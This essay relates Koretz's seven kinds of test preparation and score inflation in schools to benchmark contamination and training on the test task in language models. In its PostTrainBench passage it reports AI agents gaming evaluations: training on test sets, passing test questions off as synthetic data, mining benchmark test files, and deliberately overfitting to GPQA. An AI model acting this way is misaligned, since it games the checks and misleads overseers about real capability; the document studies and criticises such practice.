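# Legitimate and illegitimate test preparation in the training of language models

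## What a test score claims, for pupils and for language models

Test preparation is anything that teachers, pupils or developers do before a test to raise the score. Research on schools separates preparation that raises scores because pupils have learned more from preparation that raises scores and little else. The same distinction now matters for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Researchers and companies judge these models largely by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers know what kinds of tasks the popular benchmarks contain, and many train their models on similar ones. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task", which means using knowledge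 about an evaluation task during training without using the test data itself. They treat the practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Whether the higher scores are evidence of a better model is a separate question, and the answer depends on what people take a score to mean.

### Forty words out of a whole vocabulary

Someone who gives eighth graders a mathematics test usually cares about their grasp of eighth-grade mathematics rather than the particular problems on the test, which are a small sample of the subject. The test's domain is the larger body of knowledge and skill that people take the score to represent.

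In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) explains the relation with an imaginary test. A magazine publisher wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. A typical adolescent knows far too many words to check one by one, so the publisher picks 40 to test. Hardly anyone knows "siliculose" or "vilipend", so words like these would leave every applicant near zero, while words like "bath" and "carpet" would give everyone full marks. The useful words are those that some applicants know and others don't, such as "feckless" and "disparage".

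Forty words can be enough to rank applicants whose vocabularies differ a good deal, but the ranking is less reliable when their vocabularies are similar. Suppose the publisher draws the words at random from all those of medium difficulty, and that one applicant knows 80% of such words and another knows 60%. Their expected scores are 32 and 24. Chance typically moves each score by about three words, so the stronger applicant scores higher about 97 times in 100, if we treat each word as a separate draw for each applicant. For applicants who know 65% and 60%, the stronger one scores higher about 64 times in 100.

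Koretz makes the same point by replacing "feckless" on a test with the equally difficult "parsimonious". The average score over many applicants stays the same, but some individuals gain a point and others lose one. This inconsistency is measurement error, and a test with little of it is reliable. A reliable test can still be inaccurate, just as a bathroom scale can consistently read two kilos too high.

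The accuracy of a score's claims is a question of validity. Koretz insists that validity belongs to an inference drawn from a score, so everyday talk of "valid tests" is mistaken. A good final exam in a statistics course supports conclusions about a student's basic statistics but gives very weak support to conclusions about the student's mathematics in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a rival "correspondence" account that makes validity a feature of the instrument or its results, for instance because the trait being measured causes the score. They think the two accounts are compatible, with the correspondence account as a theory of what validity is and the inference account as a guide to justifying conclusions. The inference account is more useful for questions about preparation, because preparation can undermine a conclusion without changing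 the test.

Koretz then imagines getting hold of the 40 words, stopping every applicant on the way to the test and giving each a short lesson on what the words mean. Most applicants now score high, regardless of their vocabularies. Those who paid attention to the lesson beat those who didn't, including some with larger vocabularies. The publisher's ranking is worthless, even though the 40 words were well chosen and nothing is wrong with the test.

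An applicant who gets 39 right after the lesson does know those 39 words, but the score no longer indicates how many of the thousands of other words the applicant knows. Before the lesson, the 40 tested words could represent the rest because whatever had taught an applicant "feckless" (books, school, talkative parents) had also taught many other words, whereas the lesson taught only the 40. Koretz uses the example to define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than the rise in mastery of the domain.

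The same lesson can also be harmless. Koretz notes that a teacher who wants to know whether the class has learned this week's word list is not drawing conclusions about anyone's whole vocabulary, and would be delighted if everyone scored full marks. The scores can't misrepresent pupils' knowledge of a larger domain, because the test isn't meant to measure it.

### The same inference from a benchmark

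People also generalize from sample to domain when they interpret benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. For example, a model does well on a set of mathematics problems, and readers conclude that it can reason mathematically. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this kind of inference as M(F) ∧ A → I, to show that the measured scores M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with some assumptions A, which are the missing step.

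A benchmark score is an average over the items in the evaluation set. The most modest inference from it is how the model would do on new items from the same source, and the assumptions behind that inference are well understood. The estimate is sound if the evaluation items are independent of the model (so nobody trained on them), if they are independent draws from one distribution, and if there are enough of them. Some dependence is tolerable, but it widens the margin of error. Koretz's lesson on the 40 words violates the independence requirement outright.

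Most readers of a score also want to know how the model would do on other benchmarks of the same kind, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call extrapolation, or on the task in general, which they call conceptualization. Extrapolation needs evidence that results hold up when the questions, data and scoring change. Conceptualization needs an argument that the benchmark captures what matters about the task. A large, clean test set doesn't provide that evidence or that argument.

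### How a language model learns

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives text, much of it from the internet, and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then slightly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but it treats an instruction as text to complete, as the guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model might answer it, or it might write four more geography questions, because quiz sheets list questions one after another.

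Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer requests, using prompts paired with good responses. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the attempt, and training makes the attempts that passed more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives a unit test for code and an exact-match check as typical checkers. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and usually some of the later stages. The number of stages has grown. Instella-MoE, an open model, went through six, three of them before supervised fine-tuning, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

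Developers can introduce material that resembles a benchmark at every stage of training. When tasks have checkable answers, this resemblance arises with little effort, because a task that a program can score in a test can also be rewarded by a program in training. Verma's handbook uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems with its own training set, as the beginner's exercise for this kind of reinforcement learning.

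### Two ways to ask the same question

How the tester poses a question also affects the score. Base models in particular may misinterpret a short prompt, so testers often put a few solved examples before the question. This is called few-shot prompting, and "5-shot" means five examples. Few-shot prompting changes only the model's input, whereas fine-tuning changes its weights, so the effect of fine-tuning persists after the examples are gone.

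Questions with a fixed set of answers have two common formats. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both with a question about which option best describes a renewable energy source. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options (A. Coal, B. Oil, C. Solar, D. Natural Gas), and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question. The tester computes the probability the model assigns to each answer text ("Coal", "Oil" and so on) as a continuation, and the most probable one counts as the model's answer.

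Cloze scoring needs a correction for length because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A one-token answer with probability one half scores one half, while a four-token answer with probability one half at each token scores one sixteenth. The usual correction is to divide the log probability of the answer by its length in tokens or characters. Dividing by the number of tokens gives these two answers the same score.

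The choice of format changes scores a lot. Lee and colleagues tested 22 models in both formats without solved examples. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 academic and professional subjects, the models averaged 63.6% with lettered options and 40.1% with cloze scoring. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 70.8% with cloze scoring but only 34.4% with lettered options, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

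Some of the gap between the formats comes from the questions themselves. A question that begins "Which of the following" makes little sense to a reader who can't see the options, while the end of a scene reads naturally as a continuation, so neither format is clearly the true measure of knowledge. But the items are the same in both formats, so a score must also reflect something besides knowledge of the subject. Part of that is task familiarity, or how used a model is to a format and kind of question. Lee and colleagues found that solved examples narrowed the gap, but even with ten of them, models often stayed below their score in the better format.

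The choice of evaluation set-up can also change how models rank. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six small Norwegian base models with two set-ups, one using cloze and the other multiple choice. The set-ups ranked the models largely in reverse order, with a Kendall's τ of −0.6 on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite. They also differed in how they normalized and combined the scores, so the reversal can't be attributed to format alone.

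### From one training set to many

For decades, machine-learning researchers dealt with unequal preparation by standardizing the training data. In the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, adopted what scholars now call the Common Task Framework to find out whether the projects it funded were making progress. Under this framework, everyone gets the same public training data for a well-defined problem, and the organizers score the results on data withheld from the competitors. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, followed this pattern. Competitors could use the training set however they liked, but they all had the same one, so a higher score pointed to a better method.

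The arrangement protected rankings better than scores. ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, was the main contest in computer vision for years. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that Recht and colleagues later built a new test set for it using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same.

Early neural language models also fitted the scheme. In the 2010s, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task data before comparing them. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, popularized few-shot prompting as a simpler way to adapt a model to a task, and researchers stopped using a shared training set. A handful of examples in a prompt is much weaker preparation than the hundreds of thousands of task examples that newer models are often trained on, so prompting every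 model the same way does little to even out their preparation.

Today, testers usually evaluate a model as released, without training it further, a method called direct evaluation. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) points out that models have had very different training data, often proprietary, and that an inferior model may simply have had training that better prepared it for a given task. Outsiders can seldom check this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) graded 13 companies on their disclosures and found that training data was among the most opaque topics and that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. There are exceptions, such as the fully open model documented in *Olmo 3* (2025), whose developers published data from throughout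 its training.

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* likens the situation to a choice between a worse student who prepared more for the exam and a better student who prepared less. An employer would probably want the better student. But preparation often improves ability, while the comparison treats the two as separate. An applicant who spends a year reading novels will do better on the publisher's vocabulary test because their vocabulary has grown, so the higher score isn't inflated. Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation, from better teaching to outright cheating, and several of them can either improve ability or merely inflate scores.

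For language models the clear-cut case is contamination, where test questions or their answers end up in the training data, much as Koretz's applicants got the 40 words in advance. Training on the test task is harder to judge. A model that has practised on thousands of similar questions, but none from the test, may still satisfy the independence condition, and its score can be a fair estimate of how it would do on new questions of the same sort. But the score may not support the longer inferences, to other tests and to the domain. Such practice might resemble the year of novels or the lesson on 40 words, and we can't tell which from the score alone. For models, as for pupils, the question is which kinds of preparation keep the conclusions people draw from a score true.

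## Seven kinds of test preparation and the standard that sorts them

People use the phrase "teaching to the test" for both practices they admire and practices they deplore. Koretz recommends ignoring the phrase and sorting what teachers and pupils do into seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Alignment here means curricular alignment, which is matching teaching and test to the same stated goals. The classification goes back to *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001), which proposed a way to tell meaningful gains from inflated ones on tests with serious consequences.

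People who favour judging schools by their scores hope that teachers will find better methods, teach for longer and work harder. Pupils usually learn more as a result, so the gains also show up on other tests and outside school. But Koretz doubts that depriving young children of recess helps them learn, and an excessive workload can put pupils off learning. Cheating never produces the improvement that the higher score is supposed to reflect. Pupils learn nothing when a teacher corrects their answer sheets afterwards, and those who see the questions in advance learn at most the answers to those questions.

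Reallocation, curricular alignment and coaching can each produce real gains, score inflation or a mixture of the two. Koretz judges them by whether the gains carry over to other measures of the domain and to performance in the real world. If pupils score higher on one mathematics test but do no better on a different one, or at work, he considers the gain worthless.

In *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, a 2008 interview with the blogger Eduwonkette, Koretz cites the testing scholar Audrey Qualls, who said that pupils have really gained if they can perform well when they meet "unfamiliar particulars". Improvement on familiar particulars alone is score inflation. Koretz adds that employers and university teachers won't recast their problems to look like the state test.

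Pupils' scores can depend heavily on whether a test matches the exact form they practised. Lorrie Shepard's essay *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (2003) describes an experiment in which Marilyn Koczor trained some pupils only to turn Roman numerals into Arabic ones and others only to do the reverse. She then tested a random half of each group in the direction they had practised and the other half in the opposite direction. Pupils tested in the unpractised direction did worse by 35 to 50 percentile points. The pupils who did well had learned to convert numerals one way, and their scores would mislead only someone who concluded that they understood Roman numerals.

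How broadly a gain must generalize therefore depends on the conclusion people want to draw from it. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, imagines an employer near Washington, D.C., who hires school leavers from Virginia, Maryland and the District of Columbia. The three used to have different mathematics standards, but the employer expects the same competence from all recruits. For this employer, a gain that appears only on tests written to Virginia's standards is not enough.

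### Reallocation: a true score for the wrong sample

Reallocation means shifting effort, such as classroom time, homework or staff, towards tested content. For example, administrators may move their best teachers into the grades that sit important tests. Score inflation comes from shifts within a subject. Taking time from science to teach more mathematics may be a bad idea, but it doesn't make mathematics scores a less accurate measure of mathematical ability.

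Suppose a domain has two equally important halves, A and B, and pupils have mastered 60% of each. The test covers only A, so the average score is 60%, which matches their mastery of the whole domain. Teachers then move lesson time from B to A. Mastery of A rises to 80% and mastery of B falls to 45%. The score has risen by 20 points, but mastery of the whole domain has risen by only 2.5 points, to 62.5%, so 17.5 points of the gain are inflation.

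The score is accurate for A, because pupils really can do 80% of it, but A no longer represents B. If mastery of B had fallen to 40%, the entire rise in the score would have been inflation. If it had fallen further, pupils would have known less overall than before, despite their higher scores. Even if mastery of B had stayed at 60%, the score would have risen by 20 points and overall mastery by only 10.

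Koretz describes the mechanism with two sets of weights. The test weight of a piece of content is how strongly the score responds to performance on it, and its inference weight is how much it matters to the conclusion. If each set of weights adds up to one, the inflation is the sum, over all the content, of

(test weight − inference weight) × change in mastery.

In the example, A has a test weight of 1 and an inference weight of 0.5, so it contributes (1 − 0.5) × 20 = 10 points. B has a test weight of 0 and an inference weight of 0.5, so it contributes (0 − 0.5) × (−15) = 7.5 points. The total is 17.5 points.

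If A made up 80% of the domain, the same shift would raise mastery by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = 13 points, and most people would call it good teaching. Koretz counts such shifts among the goals of testing. If ninth graders do badly on basic algebraic equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations, provided the topics that lose time matter less.

Teachers can aim at tested content only if they can predict it, which they often can. Over three years, New York's eighth-grade mathematics test covered 58% of the state's standards, according to an analysis by Koretz, Holcombe and Jennings, while the Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90%. New York tested one algebra standard, on the angles formed by intersecting and parallel lines, six times in four years, but in that time never tested another, which asked pupils to understand that numerical information can take arithmetical,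 algebraic or graphical form. Nothing in the published curriculum indicated that one standard mattered more than the other.

To look for effects of this predictability, Jennings and Bearak (2014) compared pupils' results on individual questions from mathematics and English tests in three states with the share of points that each question's standard had carried in earlier years. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more points, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on them. But states may give the most points to skills that teachers would have stressed anyway, so the pattern alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from preparing for the test.

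*Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) argues that curricular alignment is a form of reallocation and can still inflate scores. Even a test that matches the stated goals can leave out most of the domain, which gives teachers a reason to neglect whatever it omits. Many policymakers expect alignment to prevent inflation because they see teaching to such a test as ordinary teaching. Koretz argues that, besides alignment, they need tests whose scores are harder to inflate, attainable targets, several measures of performance and a role for professional judgement.

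Kentucky is his main example. In the early 1990s the state introduced tests based on official standards, with rewards and sanctions for schools. Its legislature required the tests to reflect the framework of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils across the country and has no direct consequences for their schools. NAEP was therefore a natural audit test, a second test of the same domain for checking whether gains carry over. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 77th percentile. Reading scores on NAEP hadn't risen at all. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

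### Coaching: a score that overstates even the tested material

Coaching focuses on details of a test that have little meaning outside it, such as question format or scoring rules. A little of it can make scores more accurate. Young children who have never filled in bubbles on an answer sheet may lose marks on material they know, so Koretz thinks it is worth taking a few minutes to show them how. But he argues that coaching more often wastes time or inflates scores.

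Suppose a pupil knows the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Guessing blindly on the other 40 yields about 10 more correct answers, for an expected score of 70. If a coach teaches the pupil to rule out two wrong options on each of those 40 questions, guessing between the remaining two yields about 20 correct answers, and the expected score rises to 80. The pupil still knows only 60 answers, and the extra points would disappear if the questions had no options.

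After reallocation, pupils' performance on the tested material is genuine, but people can't generalize from it to the rest of the domain. Coaching differs mainly in that pupils may know less about the tested material itself than their scores indicate. One preparation book for the Massachusetts tests advised pupils to memorize common Pythagorean triples, such as 3, 4 and 5, for problems about right-angled triangles. A pupil can answer those problems without understanding Pythagoras's theorem. In New York, four of the five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation asked for the largest of four numbers, all written as multiples of powers of ten. A pupil could find it by picking the largest exponent and breaking ties with the number in front, without knowing what either means.

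Shepard reported that pupils answered 86% of decimal problems correctly when the layout was the one they knew from their test, and 46% when it was different. The arithmetic was the same, so the 86% can't be a fair measure of how well they handled decimals. A similar gap appeared in a district that relied heavily on drilling test items, where 83% of pupils chose the right answer to "87 − 24 =" but only 66% could answer "Subtract 24 from 87".

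A well-designed audit test can help distinguish coaching from reallocation. Testing the same content in new formats should lower scores raised by coaching but not those raised by reallocation, while questions on neglected content in the old format should expose reallocation. Shepard describes a 1991 study in which she, Koretz and others did something close to this in a large urban school system. They gave random groups of pupils alternatives to the official test, on which schools were under pressure to do well. One was a different commercial test that the district had used before. The researchers built another that matched the official test's content objective by objective but used other question formats. They put the matched test and the official one on the same scale using pupils in Colorado, who were equally unfamiliar with both.

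In mathematics, pupils scored eight months below their official results on the other commercial test and seven months below on the matched test. In reading, they scored three months below on both. Coaching or exposure to the official test's own questions can explain the drop on the matched test. Neglect of untested objectives can't easily explain it, because the matched test covered the same objectives as the official one. In a later account of the study, Koretz put the inflation in third-grade mathematics at half a school year.

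### Fair preparation and informative scores

In education, Mehrens and Kaminski (1989) ranked seven kinds of test preparation from most to least ethical: (1) general teaching towards local objectives, (2) teaching general test-taking skills, (3) teaching objectives that standardized tests commonly measure, (4) teaching the objectives of the particular test, (5) teaching those objectives in the test's question format, (6) practicing on a released or cloned version of the test, and (7) practicing on the actual test. They placed the ethical boundary somewhere between the third and the fifth.

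Practice on the actual test is illegitimate under both Koretz's standard and the ethical ranking. Mehrens and Kaminski place test-taking skills near the respectable end of their ranking, but Koretz treats many such skills as coaching, because they can raise a score without raising the knowledge behind it. Conversely, teaching the specific objectives of one test falls in the doubtful zone of the ranking, yet it may produce large real gains if those objectives make up most of what matters.

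An ethical ranking sorts test preparation by what the teacher did, while the validity standard sorts it by whether a conclusion drawn from the score is true. If a teacher assigns an old workbook without knowing that it contains several of this year's questions, the teacher has done nothing dishonest, but the pupils' scores no longer mean what they usually mean. Accidental contamination likewise distorts a language model's score as much as deliberate contamination does.

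Shepard's advice to schools draws on both questions. She suggests that teachers meet to separate activities that serve both the standards and the test from those that serve only the test and its scoring rules. She thinks practising essays to a set prompt is defensible if pupils also have plenty of chances to do real writing. She would refuse to tell pupils to add paragraph breaks wherever they like, a trick that works because markers read too fast to check whether the breaks make sense.

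### Does lax security explain the inflation?

Richard Phelps, a persistent critic of this research, thinks it blames the wrong cause. His main evidence is the "Lake Wobegon" scandal, named after a fictional radio town where all the children are above average. In the 1980s John Cannell, a doctor working in West Virginia, found that every state using nationally normed tests claimed to score above the national average. School districts often bought these tests off the shelf, gave them without outside supervision and could use the same questions year after year. Cannell blamed dishonest educators and lax security. In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) complains that education researchers instead blamed high stakes and the teaching they encourage.

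Part of the disagreement is over what "high-stakes" means. In 1990 Shepard counted a test as high-stakes if the media used it to rank schools and districts, and by that definition 40 of the 50 states had high-stakes testing. Phelps, in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, uses the term only for tests whose scores have consequences set by laws or regulations. By his definition, all but one of Cannell's tests had low stakes.

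Phelps then compares tests by stakes and by security. He finds no inflation in tests with tight security, whether the stakes are high, as in licensing exams and university admission tests such as the SAT and ACT, or low, as in NAEP. He argues that inflation becomes possible when schools administer their own tests, whatever the stakes. He accepts that brief practice with an unfamiliar format can help but thinks extended drilling doesn't raise scores.

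Audit tests alone can't refute Phelps. Pupils who have seen the official questions will do worse on any other test, just as coached pupils will, so leaked questions could explain the seven-month drop on the matched test. He also distrusts low-stakes audit tests because pupils have little reason to try hard on them. That objection is weaker against the Kentucky comparison, which concerns changes over time. Equally low effort on NAEP each year would lower every year's scores, but it wouldn't by itself hide a gain.

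Experiments on test preparation are a more direct check on whether coaching works. Koretz said in a 2020 interview that there are few studies of score inflation but their findings are consistent. A commentary in the Nonpartisan Education Review responds that the literature on coaching is vast and decades old. Both claims can be true, because most coaching studies measure gains only on the test pupils prepared for.

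*The Impact of Test Preparation on Performance of Large-Scale Educational Tests* (Hao, Baird and colleagues, 2025) combined 28 experiments and quasi-experiments. Preparation raised scores on the target test by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.42), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The average gain was 0.35 standard deviations for programmes that taught test-taking skills and 0.05 for those that didn't. Instruction in test-specific content raised scores by an average of 0.33, while broad instruction in the subject had no detectable effect. Other differences between the programmes may contribute to these gaps. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that preparation raises scores only when test security fails.

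Some of the results favour Phelps. On college admission tests the average effect was 0.14, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero, and this fits his point that the SAT and ACT resist inflation. Hao and colleagues also cite a synthesis of 40 studies by Kulik and colleagues (1984), in which practice on an identical form of a test raised scores by 0.42 standard deviations, nearly twice the 0.23 gained from practice on a form with different questions.

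Some of the gain from preparation may be real learning, but only four of the 28 studies checked whether preparing for one test helped on another in a similar domain. Their average effect on the other test was 0.06 with a standard error of 0.08, so the true effect could be zero or most of the 0.26 gain on target tests.

Teaching also explains the pattern Jennings and Bearak found better than leaks do. A leaked test would help pupils with all its questions, including those on rarely tested standards. And during the years when its mathematics tests were predictable, New York released every question after a single use, so teachers could study old questions but couldn't count on seeing them again.

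Phelps may well be right about the tests in Cannell's reports, since districts could easily reuse them. But lax security is too narrow to explain inflation in general. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test based accountability in schools* lists documented cases of coaching and reallocation as well as cheating. Phelps's warning still applies especially to language models, because many benchmarks are public and their questions can reach a model's training data even when nobody means to cheat.

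### The seven kinds in model training

Developers have incentives much like those of schools under pressure to raise scores. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that benchmarks have turned from research tools into exams and selection tools, and that model development increasingly focuses on scores and rankings. The table below matches each kind of preparation in schools with its nearest counterpart in model training. The match is loosest for working harder, because a model has no effort to withhold, so the closest equivalent is extra computation.

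Training on the test task has no row of its own because the same data set can belong under both reallocation and coaching. Practice questions in a benchmark's style may shift training towards the benchmark's subjects (reallocation), teach its answer format (coaching), or do both.

| Kind of preparation | Nearest practice in training a language model |
|---|---|
| Working more effectively | Improving the model's design, the training method or the general quality of the data |
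| Teaching more | Training on more text with the same broad mix of subjects |
| Working harder | Spending more computation on the same data, for example with a larger model |
| Reallocation | Giving benchmark-like subjects a larger share of the training data and other subjects a smaller one |
| Curricular alignment | Choosing training data and benchmarks to match the same stated list of target skills |
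| Coaching | Training on the benchmark's answer format, such as replying with the letter of an option |
| Cheating | Training on the benchmark's own questions or answers, or altering the reported results |

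## Cheating: training on the test's own questions

The clearest case of cheating in model training is training on a benchmark's own questions and answers. The model can then score well by reciting what it has memorized. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained small language models from scratch, the largest with 344 million weights, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set into the training text. The test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

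Adding up to 10 copies of the test to the training text barely changed the share of problems the models solved. At around 100 copies, which made up about 2% of the largest model's training text, scores jumped to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, scores fell to practically zero, the level of models that had never seen the test. The models had therefore memorized solutions without learning any mathematics that carried over to other problems. But models this small can solve almost no competition problems they haven't seen, so the experiment doesn't show what a stronger model would learn from the same material.

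### From copies to lookalikes

Training on a test's questions without the answers helps a model less than training on both. In pretraining, the model only learns to predict the text of the questions, whereas a pupil who gets them early can look up the answers. But the lack of answers gives little protection against cheating, because a developer can have a stronger model write them.

Paraphrasing or translating a test question changes its wording but leaves the underlying problem the same. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) count both as direct contamination. They cite a 2023 experiment in which training on reworded test questions enabled a model with 13 billion weights to match GPT-4, then the leading model.

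Published solutions are a harder case, because the answers to some benchmark questions were public before the benchmark existed. Software benchmarks, for example, often take a bug report from a public project and use the programmers' fix as the reference answer. A model may have learned the fix from the project, even if the benchmark never leaked.

Developers can also generate new problems from test items. *PostTrainBench* (2026) had AI agents train language models, and some of the agents cheated in ways that range from blatant to debatable. The most common method was to load the test set and train on it. Some agents pasted test questions into their scripts and passed them off as synthetic examples. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up which items of one benchmark the model it was training had failed, and generated training data to target those weaknesses. Kimi K2.5 read the test files of HealthBench,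 a medical benchmark, to learn its themes and marking criteria, then wrote training data to match. That data may contain no HealthBench questions, but the agent couldn't have tailored it so closely without reading the test.

Angulo and colleagues count exposure to a benchmark as direct contamination if keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented it. The same criterion gives a workable limit for cheating: practice is not cheating if someone who had never opened the test could have produced the same material. For example, a developer who knows only that a benchmark asks four-option science questions, and writes thousands of new ones, is training on the test task.

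This limit is disputed because people can write material equivalent to a test item without knowing about the test. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which many programmers have written without having heard of MBPP. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) counts such a function as a "semantic duplicate" of the test item, wherever it came from, if learning to write it is enough to solve the item. *DCR* (2025) goes further, and its broadest level of contamination can include ordinary news reports. For example, a report that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election contaminates a test item about Donald Trump being the 47th president.

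### Contamination without a culprit

When pupils see a test in advance, usually someone has cheated and the score is worthless, but a model's training often makes its score worthless without any misconduct. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other data sets. Developers who collect text from the web then pick up the benchmarks without knowing it.

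The developers of Soofi S, an open German and English model, contaminated their training data with test questions because of a misleading label. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes how they assembled reworded practice questions from the training sets of 25 benchmarks. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has no training set, but its whole test is stored on the sharing site Hugging Face under the site's default label, "train". The developers' software relied on the label, so reworded GPQA questions entered the training data in English and machine-translated German.

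During the training phase that used this data, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3% to 43.4%. Nobody knows how much of that rise reflects real improvement. The developers were tracking scores and would have investigated a sudden jump, but the rise was gradual and no larger than gains on some other benchmarks. They learned of the problem only when outsiders inspected the published data. The developers then withdrew the GPQA results, and a wider check found the same mistake with three other benchmarks, which they had not used to evaluate the model.

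One of the agents in *PostTrainBench*, Minimax M2.5, also trained a model on GPQA. It loaded all 448 questions, repeated them ten times and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit to GPQA. Of the two cases, only the agent's looks like cheating, but neither model's GPQA score is good evidence of how well it understands science. Angulo and colleagues accordingly use "cheated" to describe an outcome, regardless of motive.

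Blame still matters when deciding whether to trust a developer's other results. But punishing only the cases that are discovered would hurt open developers most. The outsiders could catch the Soofi S error because the data was public, and the same error in a closed model might never be found. Published documents don't make up for the missing data, since Angulo and colleagues had coders examine 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports, and only 5% fully described their controls against direct contamination.

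### How developers screen for overlap

The simplest check is to look for stretches of identical text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each test question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and searches for every piece in the training text. A question counts as clean if fewer than 20% of its pieces appear there and as dirty if at least 80% do.

Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, combined several checks. They had generated 1,535 tasks to train a model to use a computer's command line, and they compared these with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmark questions, about five million pairs in all.

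They first looked for any run of 13 or 14 consecutive words that a task shared with a test item, and found none. Next they searched for near-duplicates using two measures of similarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The first divides the number of five-word runs that two texts share by the number of different five-word runs in the two combined, and the highest score was 0.006. The second compares vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words, and the highest score was 0.083. In a separate search that counted mathematical symbols as words, they found 405 pairs that shared a run of eight. Finally, they used the language model GPT-5.6 Luna to check the full text of the 190 most suspicious pairs for copying, light paraphrase, or changes only to names. It flagged none, and the researchers kept all their tasks.

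Exact matching can miss even lightly edited questions. Changing only the middle word of a 25-word question leaves 12 words on either side, too few for a 13-word match. The later checks would probably catch such a small edit, but Zou and colleagues selected pairs for review by shared wording, so a thorough paraphrase or a translation might never have reached the reviewer. They also compared only the task descriptions, not the 2,852 recorded attempts at the tasks, which they used to train the model. Nor did the procedure cover the earlier training data of Qwen3.5-27B, the existing model they started from.

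Semantic comparison is meant to catch reworded questions. A program turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports this check for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. On average, the closest training instruction to a GDPval task had a similarity of 0.43, and the closest other GDPval task had a similarity of 0.46. A paraphrase would score about 0.93. However, an average can hide a few close copies.

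Spiesberger and colleagues tested published screening methods on semantic duplicates that the researchers had already found in training data. The best single method removed 6.5% of the duplicates of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. A clean result from standard screening therefore rules out little beyond wholesale copying.

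### Near-copies in an open training set

The duplicates came from Olmo 3's public training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of its pretraining text and all the data from its later training stages, about 260 gigabytes in total. They used embeddings to find the closest matches to each test item and had a language model judge up to 100 of them from each of five data sets. Every MBPP item had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of 468 CodeForces problems. With so many candidates per item, even a low false-positive rate could produce spurious duplicates for many items, so a second model rechecked the flagged pairs. The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark on which Olmo 3's developers had reported scores. The developers have since corrected the data.

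To see whether near-copies raise scores, the researchers took 250 murder mysteries from the reasoning benchmark MuSR and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of them, each retelling the same puzzle as a new story. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the mysteries without duplicates in the training data as on those with them. Training on texts that were similar only in topic had almost no effect.

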